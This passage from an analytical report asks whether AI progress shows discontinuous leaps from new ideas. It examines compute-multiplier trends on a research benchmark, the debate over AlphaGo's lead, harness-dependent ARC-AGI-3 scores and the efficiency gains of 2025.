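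These results are compatible because scores rise more slowly as an attempt goes on. A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 typically matches in about 17 hours what the expert achieves in 40, but the remaining 23 hours improve its score only a little. A large saving in compute can therefore correspond to a small gain in the final result. Researchers need to choose a measure before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick the first to show an acceleration or the second to deny it.

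The break in the compute multiplier held up well when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method in many ways. In every check but one, at least 91% of the resampled datasets still had a significant break. The exception left out the two newest models, and 82% still had one. The date of the break is less certain, since it fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the main resamples. The earlier trend is also uncertain because only six of the 17 models came before GPT-5.2, and its doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months.

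A break in slope is also different from a leap. GPT-5.2 had a compute multiplier of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 17 days earlier. That jump equals about 16 months of progress at the earlier rate. But GPT-5.4, released three months later, had a multiplier of only 0.21, which suggests that at least part of the jump was noise or a difference between companies.

The test also cannot identify the cause of a leap, because it doesn't hold training compute fixed and the result depends partly on how long a model spends reasoning. The same model, Claude Opus 5.0, had a multiplier of 0.58 on its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 on its highest, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress on the recent trend.

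The models improved without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the solutions the models chose to submit, and it found none with a major component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. Better models more often combined or modified known techniques instead of only adjusting settings. The benchmark gives every model a well-defined problem, so it doesn't test the judgment needed to choose one.

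A lot depends on whether the steeper trend lasts and carries over to real AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better research judgment alone makes progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

They also added the trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out this kind of judgment. The research loop then becomes self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs all experiments and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, and experiments take more than about 30%, the loop is too weak to sustain itself anywhere in that range.

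### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is probably the most disputed case of a leap in AI. In 2016, DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, much sooner than many people had expected. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly continuously, debated the case with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021 and tried to calculate how far ahead of the trend the program had been.

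He used a graph from 2014, which showed that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is normally a unit of handicap, but Christiano used it for a fixed difference in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. His estimate grew as he considered later versions and switched to Elo directly:

| Comparison with the best programs of 2012 | Progress | Christiano's estimate of the lead |
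|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGo, about four years later | 4 to 5 stones, one of them from more compute during play | roughly on trend |
| Strongest later version | 7 to 10 stones above trend, about 3 of them from compute | about 6 years |
| Strongest later version, in Elo | 3,200 points, or 16 years of progress at 200 points a year | 11 years before corrections |

He then subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play, and noted that ratings from games a program plays against itself exaggerate differences among the strongest versions. This cut the lead to seven to nine years, although his final best guess was ten. AI Impacts requires a lead of at least ten years for a substantial discontinuity, so the verdict depends on rough corrections.

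Yudkowsky suspected that someone could search through past data until they found a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He thought that going from strong amateur to top professional level in four years was an enormous leap, however many stones it amounted to. Christiano replied that the graph was older than AlphaGo and that his unit, stones, already measured differences in Elo. This answers the suspicion about the measure, but doesn't settle which version of AlphaGo to count. The first version was about on trend, and the strongest was far ahead of it. A test would have to specify in advance whether a new method counts when it first appears or after its developers have refined it.

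Even a lead of ten years would not show how much of it was due to ideas. AlphaGo had more engineering behind it than any earlier Go program, and its successors used far more compute. Christiano pointed out that very little investment had gone into Go before, which left room for a well-funded team to make rapid progress. Running the older programs with DeepMind's computing budget would help isolate the effect of compute, but it could not reproduce the extra engineering.

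Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from AlphaGo. Christiano accepted that large jumps sometimes happen in small, neglected areas, but expected them to become rarer as a technology attracts more money. Yudkowsky thought human-level AI might resemble a single invention, such as the first airplane, more than the steady output of an industry. AlphaGo is better evidence for jumps in neglected fields than in one where companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

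### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

On September 3, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

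Whether this was a leap depends on both the harness and the scale. The table extends the trend from March to July in two ways. One assumes that the percentage rises in a straight line, and the other assumes that it follows the kind of S-curve the ECI is based on.

| Score | Lead over a straight line | Lead over an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7% | about 3 months | none |
| 99.9% | about 8 months | about 5 and a half months |

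Astra's standard score is therefore almost exactly what an S-curve through the two earlier results would predict. But two results are a very weak basis for a trend, and a score near 100% is hard to place on an S-curve because tiny changes in the percentage correspond to large changes in estimated ability.

The higher score is still a real result. Both scores came from the same model, so the harness made the difference, and a better way of using a finished model fits this report's definition of an insight. But comparing Astra on OpenAI's harness with Opus 5 on the standard one would credit Astra with the harness's contribution. To measure the model and the harness separately, the foundation would have to test both models on the standard harness and again with equally good memory management.

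### The natural experiment of 2025

In 2025, developers unintentionally came close to running part of the test. Epoch AI noted that AI capabilities had risen without much growth in training compute, so better methods seem the obvious explanation.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which models one compares. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and gives it an ECI score of 150.0. The table uses two earlier models to forecast that score, at 4.5 points for each doubling of compute:

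| Earlier model | Its training compute | Its score | Forecast for GPT-5 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 141.8 | 146.3 | 3.7 points |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147.1 | 134.0 | 16 points |

GPT-5's methods look about 1.8 times as efficient as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and about 12 times as efficient as Grok 4's, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were released only a month apart. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for those two models speculative, and part of the difference probably reflects how well each company used its compute.

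Two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai allow a cleaner comparison. GLM-4.6 was released in September 2025 and GLM-4.7 in December. Epoch AI estimates that both took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but GLM-4.7 scored 2.9 points higher. However, their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the compute estimates may leave out additional training that GLM-4.7 received.

Better data is one possible cause of the gains in 2025. Researchers could separate its effect from that of other changes by using much larger models to repeat Patel and Han's comparison of old and new designs and data.

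The effects of insight and scale are harder to separate in post-training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it. Reinforcement learning mattered most, but it started as such a small share of training compute that the reported total could look almost flat in a year when companies were rapidly scaling it up.

Models also used more compute to answer questions, and the ECI cannot show how much this helped. Epoch AI's table has one score for each model, so Claude Opus 4.5 gets 149.6 whether it uses up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning or none. Developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning length and the compute used for answers within the same few months, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

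A company that still has its models from 2024 could run a better test. It could post-train an old and a new base model with each year's recipe and limit every version to the same number of tokens per answer. If most of the gain disappeared once the compute for post-training and answers was equal, 2025 would be a case of scaling that the usual figures missed. If most of the gain remained, better methods or data would explain it. That would be evidence that ideas contributed a lot, but not that there was a leap, because the best ECI scores since September 2024 have followed a nearly straight line.
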